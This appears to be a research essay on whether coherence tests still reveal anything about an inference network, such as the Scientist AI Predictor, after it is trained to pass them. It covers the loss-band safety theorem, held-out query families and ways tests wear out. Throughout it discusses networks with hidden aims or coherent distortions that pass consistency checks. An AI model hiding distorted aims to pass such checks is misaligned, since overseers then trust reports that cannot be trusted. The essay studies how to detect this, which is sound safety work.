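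The reply also explains why the timing of training could matter. A weak model may be unable to get around a test that a stronger one could pass easily, so training against the test early might change the model itself, while doing so later would only teach it to pass. Similarly, an inference network may drop a distortion early in training because that is easier than keeping it consistent across thousands of related answers. This is plausible, but the pass rate can't confirm it, because nearly all networks would pass whether training had removed their distortions or hidden them. To find out, researchers could take networks with known distortions, train them for consistency, and count how many still have the distortions.

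If training does make distorted networks rarer, the evidence comes from the training process, and a later test of the same rules adds little. An example with new figures shows why:

1. A developer trains a network and at first considers it equally likely to be distorted or undistorted.
2. The training loss turns out to be low. Suppose 90% of undistorted networks reach such a low loss, but only 30% of distorted ones do. The Bayes factor is 3, and the chance that the network is undistorted rises to 75%.
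3. The developer runs a negation test. The loss already included negation, so 99% of low-loss networks pass, whether or not they are distorted.
4. The Bayes factor of the pass is therefore 1, and the chance stays at 75%.

Once we know the loss, the test result gives us no further information about distortion; in statistical terms, the loss screens off the result. An outside auditor who hasn't seen the loss can still learn from the test. If only low-loss networks pass, 89.1% of undistorted networks and 29.7% of distorted ones will pass, which again gives a factor of 3. But this is the same evidence the developer already had. Counting both the low loss and the pass would give a factor of 9 and a 90% chance that the network is undistorted, which is too high.

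Screening-off is complete only when the loss determines how the network will do on the test. A training loss is an average, so it can be low even when the network makes large errors on rare queries, such as those about serious harm. A test aimed at those queries could still reveal something the developer didn't know. A test on new sentences could too, if the network had memorized its training examples instead of learning the rule.

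### The loss-band theorem

The 2026 safety argument for the Scientist AI is the most developed case that training makes dangerous networks unlikely. Bengio and colleagues begin with a harmful event that the designers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of this event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. With a limit of 0.69, for example, a dangerous Predictor would more than double the odds of the event.

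They then sort all possible Predictors into loss bands. Each band contains the Predictors whose values of J, the training objective, fall within the same narrow interval. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the correct posterior, but their errors can be on different queries. Two quantities describe how common the dangerous ones are:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have only their random starting values.
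- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof takes an average over the bands. Suppose there are two, and that two in a million Predictors are dangerous in one and one in a million in the other. R_shell is then the larger share, two in a million. If C_bad is 100, training can raise these shares to at most 200 and 100 in a million. The overall share is an average of the two bands' shares, weighted by the fraction of networks that training puts in each band, so it can't exceed 200 in a million, which is C_bad times R_shell.

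The theorem allows training to move networks from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, as all learning does. It assumes only a limit on how much training favours dangerous Predictors over other Predictors with a similar loss.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because they consider harms that require many mistakes in the same direction. In one of their examples, the guardrail oversees a mental-health chatbot, and the harmful event is severe harm to many initially healthy users. They suppose this would take 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

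Every Predictor in a loss band has about the same total error, which can be distributed over the queries in many ways. Only a few of these ways would hide the same harmful plan from the guardrail at every step. An appendix analyzes an idealized case in which errors are equally likely to point in any direction. If 10,000 of a million independent directions matter for the harm, those 10,000 contain 1% of the total squared error on average. The appendix's formula gives a probability of less than 10⁻⁸⁴⁹ that they contain 2% or more.

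They expect C_bad to be small because J never rewards a Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Training therefore does not directly favour the dangerous Predictors, and could favour them only if they shared some other feature that it responds to.

If this argument is right, developers can be confident in a Predictor before they run any coherence test, because the theorem doesn't use the test result. The argument affects the odds before the test, and a pass would then multiply them by a number close to 1.

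### What the theorem assumes

The theorem follows by simple algebra if C_bad exists, which Bengio and colleagues assume but do not prove. The bound is useful only if the product of R_shell and C_bad is small. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is a million, the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies. They acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice, and that R_shell being small is a conjecture not yet formally established for specific scenarios. Red-teaming could refute the conjecture by finding many dangerous Predictors within one band, but finding none would not prove it.

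The independence calculation is the least convincing part of the argument. A network uses the same parameters for every answer, so one mistaken belief can affect thousands of safety judgements. Suppose one Predictor in a thousand greatly overestimates how resilient people are. Such a Predictor could make all 10,000 mistakes in the chatbot example, and their joint probability would be about one in a thousand instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

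Bengio and colleagues would reply that such a broad error should conflict with the data and put the Predictor in a band with a higher loss. This doesn't help the main theorem, because R_shell is the largest share in any band, including those with high losses. A second version of the theorem, in the appendix, handles this better because it gives each band its own bound. Dangerous Predictors in a high-loss band then matter only to the extent that training leaves networks in that band.

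But the error might not raise the loss much. According to the appendix, the argument can fail if dangerous errors lie along flat directions, which are changes to a Predictor's answers that barely affect the loss. Many Predictors in the same band can then differ greatly in how they judge harm. J gives harm questions a minimum weight, which should make such directions less flat.

Coherence terms cannot supply the missing slope, because a consistent distortion leaves all of them at zero. The rest of J has to penalize the distortion using observations and the prior, which is difficult for harm that hasn't happened yet.

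Coherence could also increase C_bad. Bengio and colleagues list it with capability and fit to the data as ordinary features through which training might still concentrate dangerous Predictors. Scattered mistakes tend to contradict each other, so a consistency loss removes them more readily than mistakes that follow from one false assumption, which can be entirely coherent. Suppose every dangerous Predictor in a band has coherent errors, but only one in a thousand of all the band's Predictors does. If training keeps only the Predictors with coherent errors, the dangerous share becomes 1,000 times larger.

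How much this matters depends on the starting share. A thousandfold increase turns one in a million into one in a thousand, which would be alarming, but it makes no practical difference to 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. Bengio and colleagues also argue that most coherent errors are unrelated to the harmful event, so favouring coherence would not particularly favour the dangerous ones. They propose checking this by comparing networks with similar losses to see whether anything that influences training, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which networks are dangerous. A strong predictor would count against a small C_bad.

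The argument also doesn't cover harm from a single decisive wrong answer, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Even if the conjecture is correct, a Predictor could give distorted answers to a few important questions without being dangerous in the theorem's sense.

### Evidence that a theory was built to fit

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar problem, which is whether a theory gains more support from a result it predicted than from a known result it was built to fit (accommodation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews this debate. Since a theory can also explain old facts that nobody used in building it, many philosophers care less about when the evidence became known than about whether it is use-novel, meaning that the theory was not built to fit it. By this standard, coherence is no longer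 use-novel for a network once it has been part of the training loss.

Some philosophers have concluded that evidence used in this way provides no support at all. Ronald Giere argued that such facts had no chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson replied with the example of an urn containing an unknown mix of black and white tickets. If we draw many tickets, replacing each one, and 60% are black, we can infer that about 60% of the tickets in the urn are black. We built this hypothesis to fit the draws, yet they support it very well. *State of the field*, another review of the debate, describes a milder view in which accommodated evidence counts, but less than predicted evidence.

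Deborah Mayo, in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), argues that how much a passed test counts depends on how severe the test is, and that the novelty of the evidence is only an imperfect guide to severity. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. In her example, a teacher calculates a class's average exam score from the students' scores. The resulting claim about the average was certain to fit the scores, whatever they were, but the test is still as severe as possible because a false claim about the average would not have fitted them.

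In the table at the start, 97% of distorted networks pass the coherence test after training, so it is not a severe test for distortion. It can still be a severe test of whether a network has learned to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to 1, because a network that hasn't learned this will usually fail on new sentences.

A consistency check can still be a severe test of accuracy after a network has been trained on it, if the check depends on something outside the network, such as a known likelihood. MacDermott's argument requires a wrong network to have an easy way to pass. The self-consistency loss based on Bayes' rule doesn't provide one if the likelihood is known and the check covers every parameter value, because only the correct posterior can then bring the loss to zero. Training on this loss makes correct networks more common but doesn't allow wrong ones to pass,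 which is similar to Mayo's example of exam scores. However, the posterior is correct only if the assumed likelihood is.

John Worrall, another philosopher of science, focuses on whether a theory needs special assumptions to explain a fact. Planets sometimes appear to reverse direction in the sky. In Copernicus's theory this follows naturally, because we watch the planets from an Earth that overtakes them or is overtaken. The older Earth-centred theory could match the observations only by adding circles to the planets' paths and adjusting those circles. Worrall holds that the reversals strongly support Copernicus's theory, even though astronomers had known about them for centuries.

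An explicit negation penalty is a little like the added circles. If a Predictor trained with this penalty obeys the negation rule, the penalty is enough to explain why. If it obeys the rule after training only to explain the data, that is better evidence that it has learned something like a posterior. The Scientist AI objective is unfinished and could either include the penalty or train the Predictor only to explain the data.

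The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Worrall's view of what evidence can support after scientists have used it to set a theory's adjustable values. For example, sodium light passing through two slits produces bright and dark bands. If we assume that light is a wave, we can calculate its wavelength from the bands. The bands then support the specific theory that sodium light is a wave with that wavelength, but only if we already have other reasons to believe that light is a wave. Similarly, passing a check that a network was trained to pass can support the claim that this network came out as intended, but only if we have other reasons to trust the training method. It gives us little reason to trust the method itself.

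Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) argue that the risk of overfitting is another reason to prefer predictions. Data contain random errors, and a theory with enough adjustable values can fit those errors along with the underlying pattern. They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we know nothing else about the theories, Penny's success is a reason to think that she hasn't overfitted. But if we can compare how well the two theories fit the data and how many adjustable values each has, it no longer matters that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie didn't.

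Testers can rarely inspect an inference network's reasoning directly, and they would have less need for a coherence test if they could. The network has too many parameters for anyone to tell from them whether its answers come from a sound posterior or a distorted one, so testers need to know how it was trained.

### Competence, accuracy and hidden aims

A pass after training can still show that the training worked, but that is evidence of a narrower kind of competence. Suppose 99% of networks that have learned the negation rule pass a test on new sentences, and only 5% of those that have memorized their training pairs do. A pass then favors learning over memorization by a Bayes factor of about 20. But the network may have learned only to recognize a negation and subtract its first answer from 1, which requires no understanding of rain or grass. Before training, a pass was better evidence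 of general skill at inference, because a network with that skill was one of the few kinds likely to pass.

How strongly a passed coherence test supports accuracy depends almost entirely on the anchor. With a known likelihood and good coverage, a low violation is strong evidence that the posterior is correct for the assumed model. Without an anchor, it is weak evidence, and the correlation between coherence and accuracy that Paleka and colleagues found in ordinary forecasters may not hold after such training. Comparing some of the answers with known outcomes would then be more informative. Most applications are partly anchored, because the data determine some answers but not others, and a coherence test doesn't show which.

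Passing a coherence test is weakest as evidence that a network has no hidden aims. A network with consistent distortions would have passed even before training, and training also rewards networks with inconsistent distortions for making them consistent. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a similar difficulty with sensors. Sensor readings normally fit together because they reflect a real situation, but if someone tampers with the sensors to show a convincing fiction, the readings fit together because the fiction was designed to look coherent. ARC is therefore looking for ways to detect when a different mechanism produced the readings.

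In the worst case, a pass could even be slight evidence of a hidden aim. An undistorted network makes ordinary mistakes, some of which will violate the rules, while a network with a hidden aim might contradict itself less often. Suppose 99% of distorted networks passed and only 97% of undistorted ones did. Starting from a 50% chance that a network is undistorted, a pass would lower that chance to 49.5%, and a failure would raise it to 75%. Nobody knows whether real networks would behave like this. But a tester who always treats failures as evidence of distortion, and passes as evidence against it, is assuming something about how distorted networks respond to training that the test can't check.

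## Do query families kept out of training restore the evidence?

After consistency training, nearly every network passes a test of the rules in its loss, so a pass is weak evidence. Developers can instead leave some rules out of training and use them only as tests. A query family is the set of all queries related by one rule, such as every statement paired with its negation. A family is held out if the developers didn't use its rule in the training loss or to choose between trained networks. Passing a test on a held-out family can be much better evidence that a network is generally coherent, but it adds little if the held-out rule follows from the trained ones. Such a test is also far less useful for distinguishing an honest network from one whose answers are coherently distorted.

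### New sentences, new subjects and new rules

Suppose a developer uses only statements about the weather to train a network to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to 1. A tester could try new weather statements, statements about drug trials, or a different rule, such as the one for conditional probabilities. All three tests use new questions, but only the third uses a held-out family. The first two check how widely the network applies a rule it was trained to follow.

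Most tests of consistency training use new sentences. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trained models that judge whether a scenario complies with a set of rules. A model's verdict on the whole set should match its verdicts on the individual rules. Training made Qwen3-8B much more consistent on scenarios it had not seen. It changed 81.6% of the model's verdicts on whole sets but 10.3% of those on single rules. However, the trained model rarely answered "no" about a whole set, so it could have become more consistent partly by avoiding that verdict.

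In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested both new instances and new subjects. They first trained a language model to imitate flips of named coins, each with a hidden bias, and then rewarded it when the bias it stated for a coin predicted its own flips. On ten coins left out of the consistency training, the R² between stated and actual rates of heads rose from 0.24 to 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement). In a second experiment, they rewarded a model when its description of how it handled a type of request matched its responses. The match also improved for two types of request left out of training, hate speech and vulnerable audiences. But both training and tests used the same rule that descriptions should match behaviour. Without safeguards, the models tended to describe every situation with phrases such as "be safe", which are too vague to contradict anything.

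Consistency doesn't always carry over to new subjects. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) trained models to answer paraphrased questions consistently, then tested them on three other question sets. Retraining all of the models' weights markedly improved their consistency on these sets. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, one model improved slightly and another got slightly worse.

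A model that has learned a rule should also follow it when the wording changes. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, penalized small language models for contradictory probabilities and then tested them on a phrase for negation that they had not seen in training. Phi-3.5-mini's typical consistency violation was below 0.00001 with the familiar phrase and 0.0052 with the new one. The second figure is hundreds of times larger, but still far below the 0.126 of a model trained without the penalty. The model had learned something about negation in general, plus a little that applied only to the trained phrase.

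How well a model follows one rule is a poor guide to how well it follows another. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 350 questions and several logically equivalent versions of each. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but answered consistently across all versions for only 60.3%. Models handled a switch to the passive voice much better than logical changes, by 26.3 percentage points for the hardest one. A network that has learned to handle paraphrases may therefore still fail on negations, so testing an untrained rule can be informative.

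### Rules that follow from other rules

Leaving a rule out of the loss doesn't make it independent of the rules left in. The consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues show this well. The opening section's table gave five of the ten. One of the other five, which they call But, splits "A or B" into two parts that can't both be true:

Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B and not A)

If a network obeys the But, negation, paraphrase and conditional rules for every statement, it must also obey the other six rules. The paraphrase rule here covers any two logically equivalent statements.

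| Check | Rule | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Q(A) ≤ Q(B) if A implies B | But, paraphrase |
| And-or | Q(A) + Q(B) = Q(A or B) + Q(A and B) | But, paraphrase |
| Conjunction | max(Q(A) + Q(B) − 1, 0) ≤ Q(A and B) ≤ min(Q(A), Q(B)) | But, paraphrase |
| Disjunction | max(Q(A), Q(B)) ≤ Q(A or B) ≤ min(1, Q(A) + Q(B)) | But, paraphrase |
| Three-step conditional | Q(A) × Q(B given A) × Q(C given A and B) = Q(A and B and C) | Conditional |
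| Expected evidence | Q(A) = Q(A given B) × Q(B) + Q(A given not B) × (1 − Q(B)) | Conditional, negation, paraphrase, But |

The three-step conditional is the simplest case. By the ordinary conditional rule, Q(A) × Q(B given A) equals Q(A and B), and Q(A and B) × Q(C given A and B) equals Q(A and B and C). Substituting the first equation into the second gives the three-step rule. If the network breaks the ordinary rule by at most e each time, it breaks the three-step rule by at most 2e, because multiplying the first error by a probability can't make it larger.

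The expected-evidence rule takes more steps. In the rain example, we can derive it as follows:

1. "Wet" is logically equivalent to "(rain and wet) or wet", so by the paraphrase rule both get the same probability.
2. The But rule splits the longer statement into "rain and wet" and "wet, and not (rain and wet)". The last part is equivalent to "wet and no rain". So Q(wet) = Q(rain and wet) + Q(wet and no rain).
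3. By the conditional rule, the two terms equal Q(rain) × Q(wet given rain) and Q(no rain) × Q(wet given no rain).
4. By the negation rule, Q(no rain) = 1 − Q(rain).

The result is the expected-evidence rule. The derivation uses trained rules six times (paraphrase and the conditional rule twice each, But and negation once each), so if each use has an error of at most e, the errors add up to at most 6e.

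Suppose a developer trains on the four basic rules, holds out expected evidence, and the network passes. The pass shows that the network applies the trained rules to the statements in this derivation, including odd ones like "(rain and wet) or wet" that training may never have sampled. This is useful evidence, but only about new instances of the trained rules. A held-out family can add less as the consistency loss becomes more complete. A network that obeys the four basic rules for every statement is fully coherent (leaving aside conditions with probability zero), so training on all four leaves no independent law of probability to hold out.

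A held-out rule is independent if a network could break it while obeying all the trained ones. For instance, the forecaster from the opening section that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. It fails only the two conditional checks and the But check, which would require 0.5 + 0.5 to equal 0.5. Training on the seven rules it passes could produce this useless forecaster, and testing any of the other three would expose it.

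A network could give perfectly coherent ordinary probabilities and still ignore the condition in every conditional question. Suppose it gives 0.41 for wet grass, for wet grass given rain, and for wet grass given no rain. It passes the expected evidence check, because 0.41 × 0.3 + 0.41 × 0.7 = 0.41. It fails only the two conditional checks, because the probability of rain times its answer for wet grass given rain is 0.3 × 0.41, or about 0.12, while its answer for rain and wet grass together is 0.27. To find out whether a network has learned to use conditions, a developer would have to keep both conditional rules out of training.

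### Repairing answers one rule at a time

Paleka and colleagues tested whether enforcing some of these rules makes forecasters follow the others better. They built forecasters from eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama 3.1, and ran most of the models both with and without written reasoning. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles from 2024, after the models' training data ended. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of related questions for each of the ten checks, with every question asked separately.

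Paleka and colleagues' score for a violation is the profit an opponent could guarantee in a market that opens at the forecaster's probabilities. If the opponent moves the price of a statement from p to p′, the payoff is log p′ − log p if the statement is true and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false. For a negation pair with probabilities a and b, the largest guaranteed profit is

score = −2 log [√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

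Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and so do 0.89 and 0.01. The first pair scores 0.01 and the second scores 0.057, because the scoring gives the same gap more weight near 0 or 1.

The opponent's new prices are consistent, so they can also serve as repaired forecasts. If a forecaster gives 0.7 and 0.4 to two wordings of the same question, the opponent profits most by setting both to 0.555, the average in log-odds. Paleka and colleagues' program, ArbitrageForecaster, uses this method to correct GPT-4o mini's answers. The corrected answers can still break the rule being enforced, because each is repaired by comparing it with a different question. If three successive paraphrases get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the first becomes about 0.55 after comparison with the second, but the second becomes about 0.65 after comparison with the third. Repeating the repair brings the answers closer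 together.

This table shows results on news questions after four rounds of repair using either negation or expected evidence. Lower scores are better. The second column gives the correlation between each check's score and forecasting error across all forecasters, for market and news questions.

| Check | Correlation with error (market / news) | GPT-4o mini | After negation repair | After expected-evidence repair |
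|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 / −0.36 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 / 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Consequence | 0.51 / 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Disjunction | 0.14 / −0.24 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| And-or | 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.20 / 0.63 | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.92 / 0.71 | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.040 |
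| Three-step conditional | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.044 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 / −0.11 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Average of all ten | 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| Brier score (forecasting error) | | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.173 |

Negation repair cut negation violations by almost 90%, but of the scores on the other nine checks, four improved and five got worse. The conditional score doubled to 0.131, which is worse than the 0.069 that a forecaster answering 50% to every question would get by Paleka and colleagues' formula. The repaired forecaster also became less accurate. Repairing negation and paraphrase together fixed both, but left the average over all ten checks roughly unchanged and raised the Brier score to 0.202.

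A tester who checked only negation would have seen a large improvement. The conditional checks, which correlated most strongly with accuracy overall, would have revealed the problem. This is the best case for held-out families because the repair enforced one rule without improving coherence in general, and testing other rules exposed that.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that the gains did not reliably extend to other checks. Expected-evidence repair is a partial exception. It lowered the average violation on all ten checks, and the Brier score fell slightly. The expected-evidence rule doesn't logically imply the conditional rule, so the improvement on conditional checks isn't just the trained rule in another form. It is probably because each round adds answers to new related questions, which can average out some independent errors. But the forecaster still failed 87% of the conditional checks,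 down from 88%, and the share of negation checks it failed rose from 43% to 53%. The violations were usually smaller, but most remained above the tolerance.

ArbitrageForecaster does not change the model's weights, but training might teach a network something more general. GPT-4o mini is also an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Training on some rules and testing others

Dragonevskiy's experiments do change the weights. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on true and false statements and added a penalty for two kinds of contradiction. A statement and its negation had to receive probabilities that sum to 1, and a statement had to receive the same probability in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false one. He left out transitivity, the rule that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. For probabilities, this means

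Q(A higher than C) ≥ Q(A higher than B) + Q(B higher than C) − 1

In the main experiment, the penalty reduced the typical negation violation from 0.237 to 0.0015, measured as the profit an opponent could guarantee per unit staked. The average transitivity violation fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, even though training never tested transitivity. This improvement appeared in all ten runs. Training on the facts alone raised the transitivity violation to 0.020. Dragonevskiy chose which version of each network to keep by its accuracy and its scores on the two trained rules, so transitivity was held out of selection as well as training.

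This is the clearest example among these studies of consistency training that extends to an untrained rule, but the test was easy. The violation was already close to zero before training, and a network that answers 50% to everything also passes, because 0.5 is greater than 0.5 + 0.5 − 1. An earlier experiment used the same consistency penalty but lacked a term tying the probabilities of the tested statements to their known truth values. In two of its four runs, the network's answers stopped tracking the truth and were no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons. Probing found networks that gave 50% to everything and others that gave extreme, mutually consistent answers unrelated to the facts. The transitivity violation stayed below 0.008 in all four runs, so the held-out rule couldn't separate the good networks from the useless ones.

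In the earlier experiment, Dragonevskiy found no improvement beyond noise for conjunction, another untrained rule. The average violation was 0.070 before training and 0.069 afterwards. Training on facts alone raised it to 0.118, so the penalty may have prevented some damage. He had predicted that training on rules about pairs of statements would not extend to rules about three, which held for conjunction but not for transitivity. He suggests that transitivity improved because its questions shared the vocabulary of the training questions, with the same comparisons in both.

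The added truth term fixed most of the collapsed runs. With it, accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, slightly above the 83.2% for training without the penalty. But in a separate test, the truth term alone cut the negation violation by more than half, because it set a target for both a statement and its negation. The penalty for contradictions produced nearly all of the improvement across the two formats. When a developer trains with several losses, leaving out the explicit penalty for a rule may not keep that rule out of training.

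### Consistency learned from outcomes

Forecasting offers a way to train a model without a consistency penalty. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions made from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They rewarded the model based on whether its answer was right and how much confidence it had expressed, without comparing its answers to related questions. They then ran all ten of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028.

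Nine of the ten scores improved. Violations fell by 75% for conjunction, 67% for consequence and 33% for paraphrase, but only by 15% for the conditional rule and 3% for its three-step version. The average over all ten fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. The main text gives an improvement of 44%, which doesn't match the results in the appendix. On a second measure, which tests whether a violation is too large to be sampling noise, the average improved by only 4%.

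The model was trained to fit outcomes, which are a standard independent of its own answers, and it became more consistent as a by-product. This is better evidence of general skill than passing a coherence test after consistency training, because training on outcomes did not directly reward the model for making related answers match.

But negation got 46% worse. On the second measure, negation also got worse, as did disjunction. Chandak and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the training data contained few yes-or-no questions, so the model had little practice with the kind of statement that the negation check uses. Whatever the reason, a model can become more accurate and more coherent overall while contradicting itself more on one simple rule. A tester who held out only negation would have concluded that training made the model less coherent, while holding out only conjunction would have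 led to too optimistic a conclusion.

No law of probability can be held out entirely from the Scientist AI's training, because its objective must penalize any departure from the correct posterior. Developers could still leave a rule out of any explicit penalties and avoid using it to choose the network. If the Predictor then passed a test of that rule, this would suggest that it had learned the rule by fitting the data, much as Chandak and colleagues' model became more consistent by learning to forecast through outcome training.

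### The choice of test decides which errors show

Statisticians face a similar problem when they check programs that compute posteriors. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes simulation-based calibration, in which the tester draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, and uses the program to sample from the posterior given those data. If the program is correct, the true parameter behaves like another draw from that posterior, so over many simulations its rank among the samples should be equally likely to take any value.

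The tester can also compare other quantities calculated from the parameter and the data. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák et al., 2022) calls these "test quantities" and argues that the choice of quantity determines which errors the check can detect. For some simple models, the paper works out exactly which posteriors, including incorrect ones, pass for a given set of quantities.

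The earlier warning light example shows why. Suppose a network ignores the light and always gives a 50% probability that the machine is faulty. The network passes a test that checks only whether machines are faulty, because half of the simulated machines are. A second test checks whether the light is right, meaning that it is on in a faulty machine or off in a sound one. The light is right in 80% of the simulations, but the network's answers imply 50%. The second test exposes the error because it depends on both the machine and the light.

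A query family works like a test quantity in this respect. The network that ignores conditions passes the expected-evidence check and fails the conditional check for much the same reason. But simulation-based calibration has an advantage over a coherence test, because it can compare the network's answers with true answers from the simulations rather than only with each other.

Testers can check many rules at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 language models for the probabilities of 14 events defined by a stock's next-day return. They then computed the largest profit an opponent could guarantee by betting on any combination of those events. That profit is zero only if one joint distribution could have produced all 14 answers, so the test covers every rule that applies to those events. GPT-OSS-120B did best, with an average guaranteed profit of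 0.002 per unit staked, and Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, with 0.199. The models' rankings by coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. This updates Paleka and colleagues' finding with newer models, although nobody had trained them against this test.

The choice of events still matters. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks and added questions about both at once, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, more than the model's average in the main test, though adding events can never lower it. When they asked about all 14 events in a single query, the contradictions almost disappeared, probably because the model could compare its answers. A held-out test should therefore ask each question separately and include events that connect several variables.

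Dragonevskiy points out that deciding whether a set of answers is fully coherent is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. In practice, testers can check only a sample of questions, and they may miss the ones on which the network contradicts itself, just as checks on a GFlowNet's own samples can miss an entire branch.

### What a held-out pass can separate

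Suppose a network has passed every test of its trained rules, and we are considering three explanations. It may be coherent and honest. It may be coherent but distorted toward some outcome, with all its answers fitting one wrong joint distribution. Or it may have learned each trained rule separately, without becoming coherent in general. The pass rates below are illustrative, and the last column assumes the three explanations were equally likely before the held-out test.

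| Kind of network | Passes a trained rule | Passes an independent held-out rule | Chance after passing the held-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent and honest | 99% | 95% | 45% |
| Coherent and distorted | 99% | 95% | 45% |
| Learned rule by rule | 97% | 20% | 10% |

Passing the held-out test favours general coherence over rule-by-rule learning by a Bayes factor of 4.75, compared with 1.02 for a trained rule. This stronger evidence could justify more confidence in the network's competence. It also makes the honest network more likely, but only because it makes rule-by-rule learning less likely. The odds between the honest network and the coherently distorted one don't change, so with these figures the probability that the network is honest can approach 50% but can't exceed it, however many such tests it passes.

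Held-out rules can catch a distortion that training has hidden from only some of the checks. The earlier network, which gives 0.40 instead of 0.66 for rain given wet grass, might be trained with a loss that includes only the conditional rule. It could then satisfy that rule by raising its probability of wet grass from 0.41 to 0.675, because 0.675 × 0.40 and 0.3 × 0.9 both equal 0.27. A held-out expected-evidence check would expose this, since the network's other answers still imply 0.41 for wet grass.

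If the loss had also included the But, negation and paraphrase query families, training would have had to remove this conflict too. It could have done so by restoring the correct answer of 0.66, or by lowering the probability of rain to 0.13 and adjusting the other answers to match, as in the opening section. In the second case, no test of a further probability rule, trained or held out, could distinguish the network from an honest one. A comparison with weather records could, because they would show rain on 30% of days.

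## What wears a held-out test out, and what slows that?

A query family that never enters the loss can still stop being held out if developers choose among trained networks by their scores on it, publish its questions where later training data will pick them up, or rewrite the loss each time a network fails the test. Each of these makes it easier for a network to pass without the general coherence the test was meant to detect.

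### Choosing the network that passes

Suppose a training method produces only unsound networks, which have learned each trained rule separately, and each network has a 10% chance of passing a held-out test by luck. If a developer trains 20 of them, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

This assumes the trials are independent. Networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same questions, and if their results always matched, 20 attempts would be no better than one.

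The damage depends on what the 20 networks have in common. If 95% of sound networks and 10% of unsound ones pass, a single pass has a Bayes factor of 9.5. If half of all networks are sound, independently of each other, a network picked from those that pass has a 90% chance of being sound, however many others the developer discarded. This is why MacDermott recommends using a test as a final filter. But if the training method makes all 20 sound or all 20 unsound, an outsider who hears only that one network passed learns very little. A sound method is almost certain to produce such a report, and an unsound one does so 88% of the time, so the Bayes factor is only 1.14. Hearing that the other 19 failed would show that the method is unsound, because a sound method would almost never produce 19 failures. Reporting the number of attempts therefore restores most of the lost information and takes almost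 no effort.

The same problem arises within one training run if the developer saves many versions of the network, called checkpoints, and keeps the one with the best held-out score. Bengio and colleagues would choose the Scientist AI's checkpoints only by measures computed from the fixed training data. They want to prevent selection for effects on the world, but the rule would also protect a held-out family, as long as its score isn't one of those measures.

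Bengio and colleagues are more permissive about deployment. The Scaffold, the code that selects which of the Predictor's answers to release, sometimes has to choose between several. For example, publishing a price forecast can move the price, so two different forecasts might each come true if released. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for such choices, which can include "static evaluation suites", or fixed sets of tests.

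A suite used only in this way remains as informative as before about the Predictor, but becomes much less informative about the deployed system. If the Scaffold releases only answers that pass a negation check, every released answer will pass that check, however poor the Predictor is. The suite can also wear out between generations of the Predictor if developers use the answers it rejected to adjust the next training run. An auditor would then need another suite that neither the Scaffold nor the developers had used.

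### Publishing the test and revising the loss

Paleka and colleagues released their code and data, including the 3,000 checks on events up to 2028 that Chandak and colleagues later used. The correct answers can't leak because the events haven't happened yet, but the wording of the questions and the way they are grouped could end up in training data collected from the web. A later network might then practise on the same pairs that a tester will use. Writing new questions solves this problem, but they would still test the same laws of probability, which are in textbooks.

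Revising the loss is harder to notice. Suppose a developer holds out the conditional rule and the network fails the test. The developer then repeatedly changes the weight of some other loss term, retrains, and retests until a network passes. The developer has used the conditional rule's test results to choose the loss, even though the rule itself was never part of it.

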